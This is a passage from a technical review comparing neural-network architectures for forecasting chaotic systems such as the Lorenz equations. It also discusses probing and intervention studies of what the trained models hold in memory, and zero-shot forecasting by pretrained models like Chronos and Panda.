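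The transformers also trail on the sine wave, which isn't chaotic, so the growth of small errors is unlikely to fully explain their poor Lorenz scores. A lack of parameters is also an unlikely cause, because the decoder-only transformer's Lorenz error was 0.11 with 1,000 parameters and 0.10 with 100,000. One possible cause is the way a transformer marks the position of each input. If the test part of a series comes after the training part, its inputs have positions that didn't occur in training. Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-2's position markers for this reason, and Heidenreich and colleagues removed fixed position markers because the markers hurt training. Bendi-Ouis and colleagues don't describe how their transformers mark position.

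The reservoir computer won partly because of how the models were compared. The parameter budget counted only trained weights. A reservoir with three outputs and 10,000 trained weights can have about 3,300 units, with up to 11 million fixed connections among them, while an LSTM with as many trained parameters is a much smaller network. The search also covered thousands of reservoir settings but only five learning rates for each of the other models. Using a large reservoir and searching many settings is reasonable, since training a reservoir computer takes little compute.

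### Many systems, and what came after

Gilpin's 2023 comparison covers the most systems, 135, and gives the models every variable without noise. For each system, a model trains on ten typical periods, or 1,000 points, and then runs freely for up to 50 periods. NBEATS, its relative NHiTS (which also works at several time scales), transformers and the LSTM did best, and the ranking stayed about the same from very short to long forecasts. Gilpin declines to endorse any of them and thinks performance depends more on a model's capacity than on its architecture.

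Classical methods fell behind because chaotic series stay within bounds and have no lasting trend. Exponential smoothing, for example, often does well on short forecasts of business data because it extends the latest trend. On a finite sample of a chaotic series, it still fits a small trend, and the forecast drifts away from the attractor in a straight line.

The ranking of models depends on how much computation and training data are available. Reservoir computers were competitive with about a hundredth of the training time, while the transformer needed the most computation. When training series were short, one type of reservoir computer and neural differential equations (networks that learn the rate of change of the state) improved quickly as data were added, but the larger models overtook them when data were plentiful. NBEATS did well with both small and large amounts of data.

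In the 2021 version of the study, the one system in the collection that isn't chaotic, a combination of two regular cycles, was already an exception. Prophet, a method for business data with yearly and weekly cycles, did well on it. A ranking based on chaotic systems therefore may not apply to regular oscillators such as the undriven Van der Pol oscillator.

A 2026 study of the same 135 systems, *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?*, reached a different result. It gave each model 312 points, at 100 points per Lyapunov time, and had it predict the next 500. On average, the study's training-free method beat all the fully trained baselines, with a mean valid prediction time of more than one Lyapunov time, compared with an average of 14 for Gilpin's best models.

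The choice of error measure may explain much of that gap. Gilpin measures how long a forecast stays accurate by the latest time when its symmetric percentage error is below 50. He averages this error over the whole forecast so far, so a good start makes up for later mistakes. The percentage error also tends to be smaller for variables far from zero. A forecast of the Lorenz $z$ that no longer follows the true series at all still has an error of about 40%. By contrast, the 2026 study used a tight error threshold to define its valid prediction time.

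*Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* includes noisy data in its comparison. On the Lorenz system, the LSTM averaged 64.5 over twelve scores and the reservoir computer averaged 54.9. The LSTM's lead comes entirely from the three long-run forecasts from noisy data, on which it scored 51, 72 and 30 and the reservoir scored −33, 19 and −49. The reservoir averaged higher on the other nine scores. For example, it scored 99.97 on parameters beyond the training range, where the LSTM scored 60. The reservoir's results on noisy data also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 70 points on one score.

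### Why the comparisons disagree

The studies differ in at least five ways at once, and the table below lists some of them.

| Study | System | What the models see | Training steps | Test | Best learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heidenreich and colleagues | Multiscale Lorenz-96 | 8 of 584 variables, clean | 200,000 | free run | RHN with attention |
| Heidenreich and colleagues | Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | everything, clean | 115,000 | free run | RHN with attention |
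| Liu and colleagues | Lorenz-96 | noisy readings | 2,000,000 | present state | Mamba, Mamba-2 |
| Bendi-Ouis and colleagues | Lorenz | everything, clean | 900 | 15 steps ahead | reservoir, Mamba |
| Gilpin | 135 systems | everything, clean | 1,000 each | free run | NBEATS, NHiTS |
| Ma and colleagues | Lorenz | everything, clean | 4,000 | free run | LSTM–transformer hybrid |

**Visibility.** Hiding variables seems to compress the differences between models. Attention made the recurrent networks' forecasts four to seven times longer on the fully visible Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, but only about 1.3 to 1.5 times longer on Lorenz-96 with 576 variables hidden. Past values of the slow variables reveal the fast ones only roughly, which limits every model. But the two systems differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence. None of these studies ran the same models on one system while hiding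 more and more of it, which would be a proper test. Liu and colleagues don't specify which Lorenz-96 variables the models saw, so their result can't be used in this comparison. Gilpin's two studies are a little more informative, because NBEATS and the transformer were among the leaders both in the earlier study, which forecast single variables, and in the later one, which forecast the full state.

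Noise favours models that can average over many readings. That fits both the LSTM's recovery against the reservoir computer in the Common Task Framework and Mamba's success at filtering. It doesn't explain why the LSTM did so much worse than Mamba at filtering, since both can keep a running average.

A fair comparison could give models equal parameters, equal training time or equal tuning, and the choice changes which model does best. Matching trained parameters favors the reservoir computer, because its fixed weights aren't counted. Matching training time favors reservoirs and transformers. Ma and colleagues matched neither parameters nor training time. From their listed settings, their bidirectional LSTM has about 530,000 weights and their transformer about 150,000. In free runs, the median valid prediction time was 5.8 Lyapunov times for the LSTM, 2.8 for the transformer and 7.1 for the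 largest model, a hybrid that adds the outputs of the other two.

These times overstate how long the forecasts stay accurate, because Ma and colleagues set the error threshold at 0.9 and divide the error by the size of the state instead of its spread. On that scale, a Lorenz forecast that has lost all connection with the true series has a typical error of about 0.75, so it still counts as accurate until the two series happen to be unusually far apart. The order of the three models may well be right, since Ma and colleagues trained each of them 100 times, but the times can't be compared with those from other studies.

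Earlier studies disagreed on whether reservoir computers beat deep networks on chaotic systems, and Gilpin offers the best explanation. If researchers leave the length of history untuned at a single step, a transformer or RNN gets no past values, while a reservoir computer still carries its own memory, so part of the reservoir's advantage comes from the untuned setting. Gilpin's own study undertuned the reservoir, since he tuned only the setting closest to memory length and left the reservoir at 500 units with a standard scaling. CogScale tuned the scaling, and its reservoir came first.

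The better and worse models differed in more than their gates and attention, and some settings were never tuned. Heidenreich and colleagues started every Lorenz-96 and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky model at a learning rate of 0.01, which may be too high for some of them. Their transformers used dropout, as did those of Ma and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues, and in all three studies the plain transformer did worse than a model with a recurrent state.

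None of these studies trained recurrent networks with the forcing methods that keep gradients bounded on chaotic data. Heidenreich and colleagues used ordinary teacher forcing and left training on the model's own predictions to future work. Hess and colleagues' RNN beat an LSTM when trained with generalized teacher forcing, so Gilpin's plain RNN may have quickly left the attractor because of how it was trained. The training method matters less for filtering, where the model gets a new reading at every step and doesn't have to generate the chaotic trajectory itself.

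### Which rankings hold up

The best-supported finding about architecture is that recurrence and attention work well together. Heidenreich and colleagues found that attention improved all three of their recurrent networks on both chaotic systems they tested, and Ma and colleagues' hybrid did better on the Lorenz system than either of its parts alone. The gain is less reliable outside chaotic systems. On three of the seven real-world series that Heidenreich and colleagues tried, such as road traffic, attention made the LSTM slightly worse, and no architecture was best on every series.

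Mamba is the strongest single candidate at small sizes. It was first or tied for first among the trained networks on two quite different tasks, the Lorenz system in CogScale and Lorenz-96 in Liu and colleagues' study. Not all state-space models do as well. Spacetime scored 39.5 in the Common Task Framework, far below the LSTM.

Reservoir computers do well on clean data when data or computing time is limited. CogScale, Gilpin's 2023 study and the noise-free parts of the Common Task Framework all show this. The evidence that they are weak under noise comes mainly from the Common Task Framework, and better settings might reduce that weakness.

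The transformer's ranking depends most on the set-up. It was in the leading group in Gilpin's study, last in CogScale, and ahead of the LSTM but behind Mamba in Liu and colleagues' study. I expect a transformer with a tuned window, suitable position markers and no dropout to do better than it did in the smaller studies, but nobody has run that comparison across these tasks. Ostrow and colleagues at least removed depth as a difference by comparing one-layer transformers with one-layer LRUs on noisy Lorenz data.

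NBEATS's lead comes from tests on 135 systems, but all of them have only a few variables and the data were clean. With many variables and little data, simpler methods can do better. *LSTM Variants for Chaotic Dynamical Systems* describes a benchmark based on a simulated nuclear reactor, in which two regression-based methods, PyKoopman and SINDy, beat general-purpose deep networks.

Methods that use a system's known equations usually beat models that learn from data, sometimes by a lot. In Liu and colleagues' simulation of a small drone, the extended Kalman filter's error was 0.29 and Mamba-2's was 5.7. The exception was locating a moving target from its compass direction alone, where Mamba's error was 168 and the best classical filter's was 181. The classical filters had the right equations there too, but their approximations handle that geometry badly.

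## What do trained models hold in memory?

A model that receives only the $x$ variable of the Lorenz system cannot predict it well unless some of its internal numbers stand in for $y$. Researchers can't tell from forecast scores what form those numbers take, or whether the model also keeps $z$, so they record the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and compare them with the true state. Small models hold the unseen variables, often in an arrangement that resembles the attractor. The evidence that the models use this information is weaker, and the best of it comes from a simple spring rather than a chaotic system.

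### Comparing activations with the true state

A decoder is a small separate model that takes the activations as input and outputs a variable that the first model never received, such as the Lorenz $z$. Researchers fit it on some of the data, test it on the rest, and usually score it by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (z_t - \hat z_t)^2}{\sum_t (z_t - \bar z)^2}$$

where $\hat z$ is the decoder's output and $\bar z$ the average of the true values. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), which decodes simulated pendulums and carts, adds a control by training a decoder on shuffled targets and reporting every other error as a percentage of that one's.

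A linear decoder outputs a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear one is a small neural network. The linear kind reveals more about the model, because a neural network can compute a variable that the activations contain only indirectly. In the Lorenz system, for example, reversing the sign of $x$ at every past step leaves $z$ unchanged. If the activations are weighted sums of past $x$ values, their signs reverse too, so a linear decoder's outputs for the two histories deviate from its average in opposite directions, even though $z$ is the same. Its error is therefore lowest when it always outputs the average $z$. A nonlinear decoder can avoid this problem by computing squares and products.

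In another test, researchers take each moment in the data and list the 20 other moments with the most similar true states and the 20 with the most similar activations, then count how many appear on both lists. A high overlap means that the model keeps similar states close together, as a good delay embedding does.

Researchers can also read a transformer's attention weights, but a large weight doesn't measure how much an input changes the prediction. The layer transforms the inputs before adding them up, and a residual connection usually carries the latest input straight to the output layers.

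### Lorenz from one noisy variable

Ostrow and colleagues applied the decoding and neighborhood tests to one-layer transformers and one-layer LRUs. They simulated 2,000 Lorenz trajectories of 600 steps with a time step of 0.01, dropped the first 100 steps of each, and added noise with a variance of 0.1 to $x$, the only variable the models received. Each model learned to predict the next value. They trained about 25 networks of each architecture at each size (10, 25, 50 or 100 hidden units) and ran the tests every 50 passes through the data.

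The LRUs did better than the transformers on every test before training, and all their scores improved further with training. The transformers started far behind and gradually approached the LRUs. The LRUs also predicted slightly better at every size. Feedforward networks that received an explicit list of 10 to 100 past values did about as well as the LRUs, so on this task the recurrence formed a good delay embedding but did not improve on an explicit one.

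The noise may have narrowed the gap in prediction. Its standard deviation is 0.32, and $x$ typically changes by about 0.43 in one step. If the targets were noisy and the series unscaled, even a perfect forecast of the clean value would have about half the error of repeating the last reading, so one good model could beat another by only a little.

In two sample models trained without noise, only the LRU's activations formed a recognizable butterfly, but a numerical comparison favored the LRU less clearly. Ostrow and colleagues measured how many dimensions the activations fill, using the participation ratio $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. The ratio is about 2 for the true attractor, 2.47 for the transformer and 1.29 for the LRU. The LRU had therefore flattened the attractor more, which they connect to its greater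 sensitivity to noise. When they raised the noise variance from 0 to 0.1, the LRU's error grew by a larger percentage than the transformer's. Part of that difference arises because the LRU started from a lower error, and it still performed better at every noise level.

Across all the trained networks, which covered two architectures and four sizes, prediction quality had a correlation of 0.76 with nonlinear decoding, 0.64 with neighborhood overlap and 0.56 with linear decoding. LRUs scored better on both decoding and prediction, so some of the correlation may reflect other differences between the architectures. A stronger test would compare networks of one type and size that differ only in their random starting weights.

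### Why an untrained recurrence already contains the hidden state

The LRU's head start needs an explanation, because an untrained network has learned nothing about the Lorenz system. Ng and Kutz (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Neural Networks as Time-Delay Embeddings*, studied the plain linear recurrence

$$h_{k+1} = W h_k + y_k + b$$

where $y_k$ is the observation. Anyone who knows $W$, $b$ and two successive hidden states can recover the observation between them by subtraction. A stack of successive hidden states therefore carries the same information as a stack of observations. Ng and Kutz prove that the stack of states is a valid embedding whenever the stack of observations is one, for any symmetric $W$ and for others that meet a condition on how much $W$ stretches vectors. Training plays no part in the proof. It does affect quality, since the embedding is more robust when $W$ never lengthens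 a vector.

Their theorem concerns several hidden states together, while a decoder usually reads only the latest. A single state can be enough if it contains units that forget at different speeds. Suppose that one unit halves its old value at each step before adding the new $x$, and another multiplies its old value by 0.9. If $x$ has been changing by a steady amount $\Delta$ per step, the first unit holds $2x - 2\Delta$ and the second holds $10x - 90\Delta$. Five times the first minus the second is $80\Delta$, which gives the rate of change. At a step of 0.01, the first Lorenz equation says that $y = x + 10\Delta$, so

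$$y = 1.1875\,h^{(1)} - 0.1375\,h^{(2)}$$

A linear decoder can thus read the unseen $y$ from two untrained units. Real trajectories curve, so two units give only an approximation, but a layer with 100 different units can correct for the curvature. An untrained attention head computes something close to a plain average of its window, which contains much less information about the order of events.

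High decoding scores from a recurrent network are therefore weak evidence that it has learned anything. The gain in score over the same network before training, which Ostrow and colleagues measured, is more informative.

### What a single attention head cannot compute

Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, started with a system simple enough to solve by hand, a mass on a spring with light friction. The model received only the position, 25 times a second. For this system the next position is exactly a weighted sum of the last two:

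$$x_{t+1} = a_1 x_t + a_2 x_{t-1}, \qquad a_1 = 2e^{-\gamma\Delta t}\cos(\omega\Delta t), \qquad a_2 = -e^{-2\gamma\Delta t}$$

Here $\omega$ is the angular frequency, $\Delta t$ the time between samples and $\gamma$ the rate at which friction shrinks the swings.

Duthé and colleagues stripped the transformer down to one attention head, with no residual connection and no further layers. Apart from a constant, its prediction from two past values is

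$$\hat x_{t+1} = w\,(\alpha_1 x_t + \alpha_2 x_{t-1}), \qquad \alpha_1, \alpha_2 > 0, \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1$$

The softmax function makes the attention weights $\alpha$ positive. The output weight $w$ can have either sign, but it multiplies both terms, so the coefficients $w\alpha_1$ and $w\alpha_2$ must have the same sign.

With a stiff spring, the mass swings 7.12 times a second, and Duthé and colleagues report the coefficients $a_1 = -0.4352$ and $a_2 = -0.9802$. The formula gives $-0.428$ for the first, but the difference is too small to matter here. Both coefficients are negative, so one attention head can match them with $w = -1.415$ by putting 31% of its attention on the latest value and 69% on the one before. The trained model reproduced the swing, its frequency and its decay.

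With a spring a quarter as stiff, the frequency falls to 3.56 cycles per second, and the formula gives $a_1 \approx 1.24$ and $a_2 \approx -0.98$. No value of $w$ produces coefficients with opposite signs. The trained model's output still fluctuated, but its spectrum had no peak at the true frequency.

The friction and the sampling rate were the same in both cases. The sign of $a_1$ is the sign of $\cos(\omega\Delta t)$, which is positive whenever the samples are less than a quarter of a cycle apart. The stiff spring had 3.5 samples per cycle and the soft one had 7, so the single head failed on the better-sampled oscillator. As sampling becomes finer, the coefficients approach 2 and $-1$, which amounts to continuing in a straight line from the last two points, and a head that can only average and rescale cannot do that.

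A second head removes the obstacle, because each head has its own output weight. If one head puts 90% of its attention on the latest value and the other puts 90% on the earlier one, output weights of 1.52 and $-1.26$ give the coefficients 1.24 and $-0.98$. Duthé and colleagues trained a two-head model on the soft spring, and it reproduced the motion with output weights of 1.087 and $-1.244$. Those two weights can't fully explain how the model works, because with fixed attention weights the coefficients would have to add up to $-0.157$, whereas the true ones add up to 0.26. The difference must come from another scaling inside the heads or from attention that shifts with the input.

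An ordinary transformer also has a residual connection, which gives the latest value its own coefficient. This fixes the two-value case with one head, but with a longer window, a single head still gives all the older values coefficients of the same sign. The limit therefore applies to a stripped-down layer, and Duthé and colleagues present it that way.

They also tried two masses joined by springs. When the model received both positions, three past samples were enough for it to find both frequencies of the motion. When it received only one position, it needed four, which matches the four numbers in the state (two positions and two velocities). The single head worked here despite the sign limit, and the sampling rate may again be the reason. At 25 samples a second, the masses, springs and friction they list imply coefficients of about $-0.07$, 0.00, $-0.13$ and $-0.94$, none clearly positive.

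### Velocity from five positions

For the Van der Pol oscillator, Duthé and colleagues restored the residual connection and the nonlinear layers. They set $\mu = 0.5$, trained on short trajectories from 1,500 random starting states with a step of 0.1, and tested one-step predictions on a long trajectory along the limit cycle. They compared the transformer, which received five past samples, with a feedforward network that received only the latest one. The table gives mean squared errors, which for the networks are averaged over ten training runs.

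| Model | Position and velocity visible | Position only |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network, latest sample only | 0.00000015 | 0.025 |
| Transformer without position markers | 0.00000028 | 0.0018 |
| Transformer with position markers | 0.00000010 | 0.000021 |
| Cubic regression on five samples | 0.00071 | 0.0022 |

With both variables visible, attention gave no real advantage, as expected when the present state determines the next. With the velocity hidden, the feedforward network was no better than a forecast that repeats the last value, which would have an error of about 0.02. Without information about whether the position is rising or falling, a network does best by predicting something in between. The transformer's error was about 1,200 times lower than the feedforward network's, so it must have extracted the direction of motion from the window. Showing this doesn't require a decoder,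 because subtracting the present position from an accurate prediction of the next one reveals the velocity.

Duthé and colleagues found that the transformer separates the two cases through the number its attention layer adds, which takes two values at each position, one for each direction. When they gave the layer two internal numbers instead of one, the activations traced a closed loop, like the limit cycle.

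The attention patterns depended on whether the model had position markers, which indicate how old each input is. Without them, the weights were almost equal, so the layer averaged the five values. The average still reveals the direction, because it lies below the latest value when the position is rising. With markers, the weights varied with the age of the input, and the error fell by a factor of 86 in the version with two internal numbers. Duthé and colleagues note that the patterns can also vary between training runs on the same system, so a single attention map is poor evidence that a model uses a particular method.

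A model can predict the next step accurately without keeping different states apart. Duthé and colleagues also trained transformers on the velocity at one point behind a cylinder in a flowing fluid, for a range of Reynolds numbers (a measure that rises with the speed of the flow). The models stayed stable as one-step predictors whether or not they received the Reynolds number as an input. Without it, the loops for different flows overlapped in the activations, and reconstructing the whole velocity field from those activations gave about 70 times as much error as with it. A model that only has to predict the next sample doesn't need separate representations for flows that behave alike over a few samples.

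Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, looked for signs of delay embedding in a two-layer transformer. They multiplied the attention matrices of the two layers to estimate how the output depends on each past position, and measured how many independent patterns the product contains. Across Lorenz-96 systems with 3 to 25 variables, that number rose linearly with the dimension of the attractor, even though the model received only one variable from each system. The model also behaved increasingly like a predictor that uses a longer history. Both results fit Takens' theorem, but they are correlations, and Bao and colleagues did not alter the attention patterns to see whether forecasts depended on them.

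### Structure inside recurrent networks

Researchers can work out a recurrent network's resting points and the paths around them from its weights, without a decoder. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, did this for piecewise-linear networks, whose resting points have an exact formula within each linear region. Their algorithm finds a saddle, a resting point that attracts in some directions and repels in others, and computes those directions. It then follows them into each neighboring region, fitting a new piece there.

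They first trained a network with a two-dimensional hidden state on a Duffing oscillator with friction and no external force. The trained network had a stable fixed point for each of the oscillator's two potential wells and a saddle point between them. The states that run into the saddle form a line separating the starting points that end in one well from those that end in the other, and this line agreed with the motion of the true system.

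On the Lorenz system, a network with three hidden numbers had the right three resting points: two unstable ones at the centers of the wings and a saddle at the bottom. Judged by eye, the surfaces leading into and out of the saddle closely resembled those that Eisenmann and colleagues computed from the Lorenz equations, although the training data came only from the attractor. Their quality score of 0.78 measures only how well the algorithm traced the network's own surfaces. Both networks had as many hidden numbers as the system has variables, so the result concerns the rule that the network learned more than how it stores the past.

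Larger networks can confine the motion to a small part of their state space. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, built networks of 64 units for a noisy Van der Pol oscillator and 512 for a noisy Lorenz system. Individual units show irregular traces, but projecting the activity of all units onto a plane recovers the Van der Pol limit cycle, and a three-dimensional projection recovers the Lorenz butterfly. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues imposed this structure by forcing the weight matrix to keep activity in the chosen subspace. They also fitted the network directly to the equations' rates of change, without training it on sequences, so their results don't show that ordinary training leads to such structure.

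*Replicating chaotic dynamics from sparse sensors with recurrent latent states* (2026) has evidence of the second kind, but for a simulated fluid flow instead of the Lorenz system. A recurrent network was trained only to reconstruct the flow from a few sensors, yet its hidden states settled onto an organized, folded shape. A reservoir computer was trained to predict those hidden states one step ahead. When it then ran on its own predictions, it stayed on the same shape and did not collapse into a loop.

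### When a decoder succeeds and the model ignores the variable

A decodable variable may have no effect on the model's output. The Lorenz task of Ostrow and colleagues shows how this could happen. With $x$ and $y$ fixed, changing $z$ by $\delta z$ changes the next $x$ by only

$$\delta x \approx -\tfrac12\,\sigma\, x\,\delta z\,(\Delta t)^2$$

At $x = 10$ and a step of 0.01, an error of one standard deviation in $z$, about 8.6, changes the forecast of the next $x$ by 0.04, while the noise in each reading is 0.32. A one-step forecast therefore needs $y$ but gains almost nothing directly from $z$, though $z$ may help a little in estimating $y$ from noisy readings. A decoder could find $z$ in the activations just because the past values of $x$ determine it.

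The only direct test is to change the activations and watch the output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen did this in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) with a small transformer trained on symbols from a source that switches at random between three hidden states. The ideal predictor tracks the probability of each state given the symbols so far, and a formula gives the correct output for any set of these probabilities. They fitted linear decoders for the probabilities, then shifted the activations along each decoder's directions by an amount that should have produced a chosen set of probabilities. They compared the model's new output with the correct one. For comparison, they also found directions by optimizing the effect of the edits themselves.

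| How they found the directions | Decoding error | Output error after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.00009 | 0.21 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Optimizing the edits directly | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The decoder with by far the lowest error had found directions that the model barely uses. Emneby and colleagues trace this to the formula for a decoder's weight along one principal direction of the activations:

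$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\text{var} + \lambda/n}$$

Here cov is the direction's covariance with the target, var is its variance, $n$ is the number of samples and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty, which is zero for ordinary least squares. With no penalty, a direction in which the activations hardly vary has a tiny denominator and can get a large weight. For example, a direction with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001 gets a weight of 10, twenty times that of a direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5. Setting $\lambda/n$ to 0.01 cuts the first weight to about 0.1 and leaves the second almost unchanged. The unpenalized fit may still score well on fresh data, because a faint trace of the variable can be reliable without affecting the model's output.

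Similar failures have turned up in larger models. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tests language models on sequences from hidden-state sources. Replacing the decoded probabilities usually steered the predictions, but in OLMo-2-1B even replacing the entire activation had no effect, although a decoder scored a high $R^2$. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines networks that solve Sudoku and mazes. Removing the directions found by a decoder changed their behavior about as little as removing random ones. Random directions are a necessary control because deleting any part of a network's activations may do some damage. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses as many random directions as the decoder supplied.

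### Editing what a model knows about an oscillator

The intervention closest to the benchmark systems is on an undamped spring. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers of different sizes on 5,000 series of 65 steps, with the position and velocity both visible. The frequency $\omega$ and the time step $\Delta t$ changed from one series to the next, so the hidden quantity was the rule, not the state. The exact rule multiplies the present position and velocity by a matrix:

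$$\begin{bmatrix} x_{n+1}\\ v_{n+1}\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} \cos\omega\Delta t & \frac{1}{\omega}\sin\omega\Delta t\\ -\omega\sin\omega\Delta t & \cos\omega\Delta t\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x_n\\ v_n\end{bmatrix}$$

A model could also use one of two standard approximations. One combines several past rates of change, and the other adds up higher derivatives. Kantamneni and colleagues looked in the activations for the coefficients that each of the three methods needs. They also predicted the activations from the coefficients alone, to measure how much of them the coefficients explain. They then replaced the real activations with these predictions and let the model finish its forecast.

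| Method | Best decoding score | Best share of activity explained | Models that beat guessing after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several past rates of change | 0.66 | 0.42 | 11 of 25 |
| Higher derivatives | 0.67 | 0.53 | 11 of 25 |
| Exact matrix | 0.84 | 0.78 | 18 of 25 |

Decoders found the coefficients of all three methods in the transformers, but the swap favored the exact matrix, whose errors were about ten times smaller than those of the other two. The coefficients all depend on the same frequency and time step, so storing one set makes the others partly decodable. When Kantamneni and colleagues built artificial activations from the exact matrix only, decoders still found the other two sets with scores close to those from the real activations.

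In a further test, they recomputed the coefficients for a different time step and inserted the matching activations into the model. Its predictions shifted as if the series had that time step. This is much stronger evidence than decoding because it shows that changing the stored rule changes the forecast as the equation requires. Some related experiments instead edit an input token that carries a system's parameter, which provides evidence about whether a model can predict behavior it was never shown.

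The swap only had to beat always predicting the average to count as a success, which is a low bar. The models had one attention head per layer, and the data had no noise. With friction added, the best decoding score for the exact matrix fell from 0.84 to 0.54, and the share of activity the matrix explained fell from 0.78 to 0.16. The summary of results lists no successful intervention for the case with friction.

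These studies include no comparable test for a hidden variable of the Lorenz system. One could take a model that receives only $x$, replace the part of its activations that encodes $y$ with the value from another trajectory, and check whether the next prediction changes by $\sigma\,\delta y\,\Delta t$. At a step of 0.01, that is a tenth of the change in $y$, which is large enough to detect. Testing $z$ would require a longer forecast, because its effect on $x$ grows with the square of elapsed time.

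## Can a model work out an unfamiliar system from the sequence alone?

In most of the tests so far, the model was trained on the same system it later had to forecast, so its weights could store the rule. In zero-shot forecasting, a model already trained on other data is given part of a sequence from a new system, called the context, and must continue it without any change to its weights. Its only information about the new system comes from the context. A large model trained once and then used for many purposes is called a foundation model.

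Several pre-trained models forecast unseen chaotic systems well, sometimes better than networks trained on the same few hundred points. It is much less clear how often they work out the system's rule, because a short program matches or beats many of their scores by finding a similar moment in the context and copying what came next.

### A language model continues the logistic map

Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*. They gave LLaMA-2, a 13-billion-weight language model trained only on text, up to about 1,000 values of a noisy logistic map at $r = 3.9$. They rescaled the values, wrote each as a three-digit number, separated them with commas and added no instructions.

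The noise enters before the parabola $f$ acts:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t + \epsilon_t)$$

The right prediction is therefore a bell curve centred on $f(x_t)$, with a width proportional to the steepness of the parabola at $x_t$. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next digit, and each further digit divides the range more finely. This let Liu, Boullé and colleagues read the model's whole predicted distribution and compare it with the true bell curve.

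The mismatch shrank roughly as a power of the number of values in the context. The predicted width also varied with $x_t$, as the equation predicts. LLaMA-2's error fell along a curve similar to those of small models that take only the current value as input and are trained on the series by gradient descent.

The model could have produced this result without learning the governing principles that the title credits it with. Among 1,000 past values, roughly 20 lie within 0.01 of a typical present value. The average of the values that followed those 20 gives the centre of the bell curve, and their spread gives its width, so the model need not learn the parabola.

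The test is now mainly of historical interest. Liu, Boullé and colleagues note that they did not try LLaMA-3, although it was already out. A larger LLaMA-2 behaved in much the same way. A current language model that can run code could plot each value against the next and fit the parabola, but that would be a different test.

### Chronos on 135 chaotic systems

Zhang and Gilpin ran the first large zero-shot test, on Gilpin's collection of chaotic systems. The test included Chronos, which uses the architecture of a language model but was trained on about 100 billion observations from 42 real and synthetic sources. None of those sources was a dynamical system, so the test systems were new to the model. This is a clear advantage, because developers have already trained on much of the world's public time-series data, and it is hard to find real series that were not in a foundation model's training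 data.

Chronos received 512 points of one variable as context, about 17 Lyapunov times. Its competitors trained from scratch on the same points, with the length of history tuned for each system. The three largest versions of Chronos, with 46 to 710 million weights, beat the LSTM, the small transformer, a reservoir-type method and TiDE, a feedforward forecaster, and only NBEATS did about as well. The best valid prediction times were about one Lyapunov time.

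That comparison favours Chronos, because 512 points is very little data for training a network. Zhang and Gilpin acknowledge that the trained methods forecast further ahead with more data. They also found that a different starting point on the same attractor could make Chronos's forecast much worse.

Two of their checks suggest how Chronos works. They measured how closely the last 30 points of each context resembled some earlier stretch, and Chronos's accuracy depended on this resemblance much more than NBEATS's did. They also cut the context into blocks, shuffled all but the last, and compared forecasts from this shuffled context with forecasts from the last block alone. The shuffled context gave better forecasts when the blocks were long enough. So Chronos was using short episodes from the distant past, even when they were out of order.

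### Panda, DynaMix and ChaosNexus

Later models trained on simulated chaos. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *Panda*, bred their own training systems from 129 published ones. They took two systems, $f_a$ and $f_b$, changed their parameters slightly at random, and let the first drive the second:

$$\dot x = f_a(x,t), \qquad \dot y = \kappa_b f_b(y,t) + \kappa_a f_a(x,t)$$

The constants $\kappa$ put the two on a similar scale. A series of tests removed any combination that came to rest, repeated itself, ran off to infinity or did not show a positive Lyapunov exponent, leaving about 20,000 systems.

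Panda is a transformer with 21 million weights. It groups every 16 samples into one patch, and its attention layers alternate between comparing patches over time and comparing the variables with one another. It predicts a block of future values at once and feeds the block back in to forecast further ahead.

For testing, Lai and colleagues held out 20 of the original 129 systems and every combination descended from them, about 9,300 systems in total. A test system may still have had one parent that was in the training data. Panda had lower short-run errors than DynaMix and three general forecasters, Chronos, TimesFM and Time-MoE. It also beat a copy of Chronos further trained on Panda's data.

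Panda's lead over the retrained Chronos disappeared in long runs. Over 512 steps, Panda's $D_{\text{stsp}}$ was 3.9 and Chronos's was 4.7, but over 3,072 steps, Panda's was 6.1 and Chronos's was 5.9. Panda's forecasts eventually drift to the average, which squared-error training encourages. Chronos avoids this by repeating pieces of its context.

In the study's most informative experiment, Lai and colleagues kept the total number of training points constant but varied the number of systems they came from, from about 156 systems with 128 starting states each to 20,000 systems with one each. Errors on unseen systems fell steadily as the number of systems rose. Training on many kinds of motion therefore gives Panda a benefit that more data on the same kinds does not.

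Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, aimed at the long run from the start. Their DynaMix has only about 10,000 weights and trained on 34 three-variable systems, some chaotic and some cyclic. It blends the outputs of several small piecewise-linear RNNs, called experts:

$$z_{t+1} = \sum_j w_{j,t}\,\big(A_j z_t + W_j\,\Phi(z_t) + h_j\big)$$

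Here $\Phi$ sets some of the state's negative entries to zero. At every step DynaMix computes the weights $w$ by comparing its current state with all the points in the context, so the context determines which experts have the most weight and when. Training used the interval forcing of Mikhaeil and colleagues.

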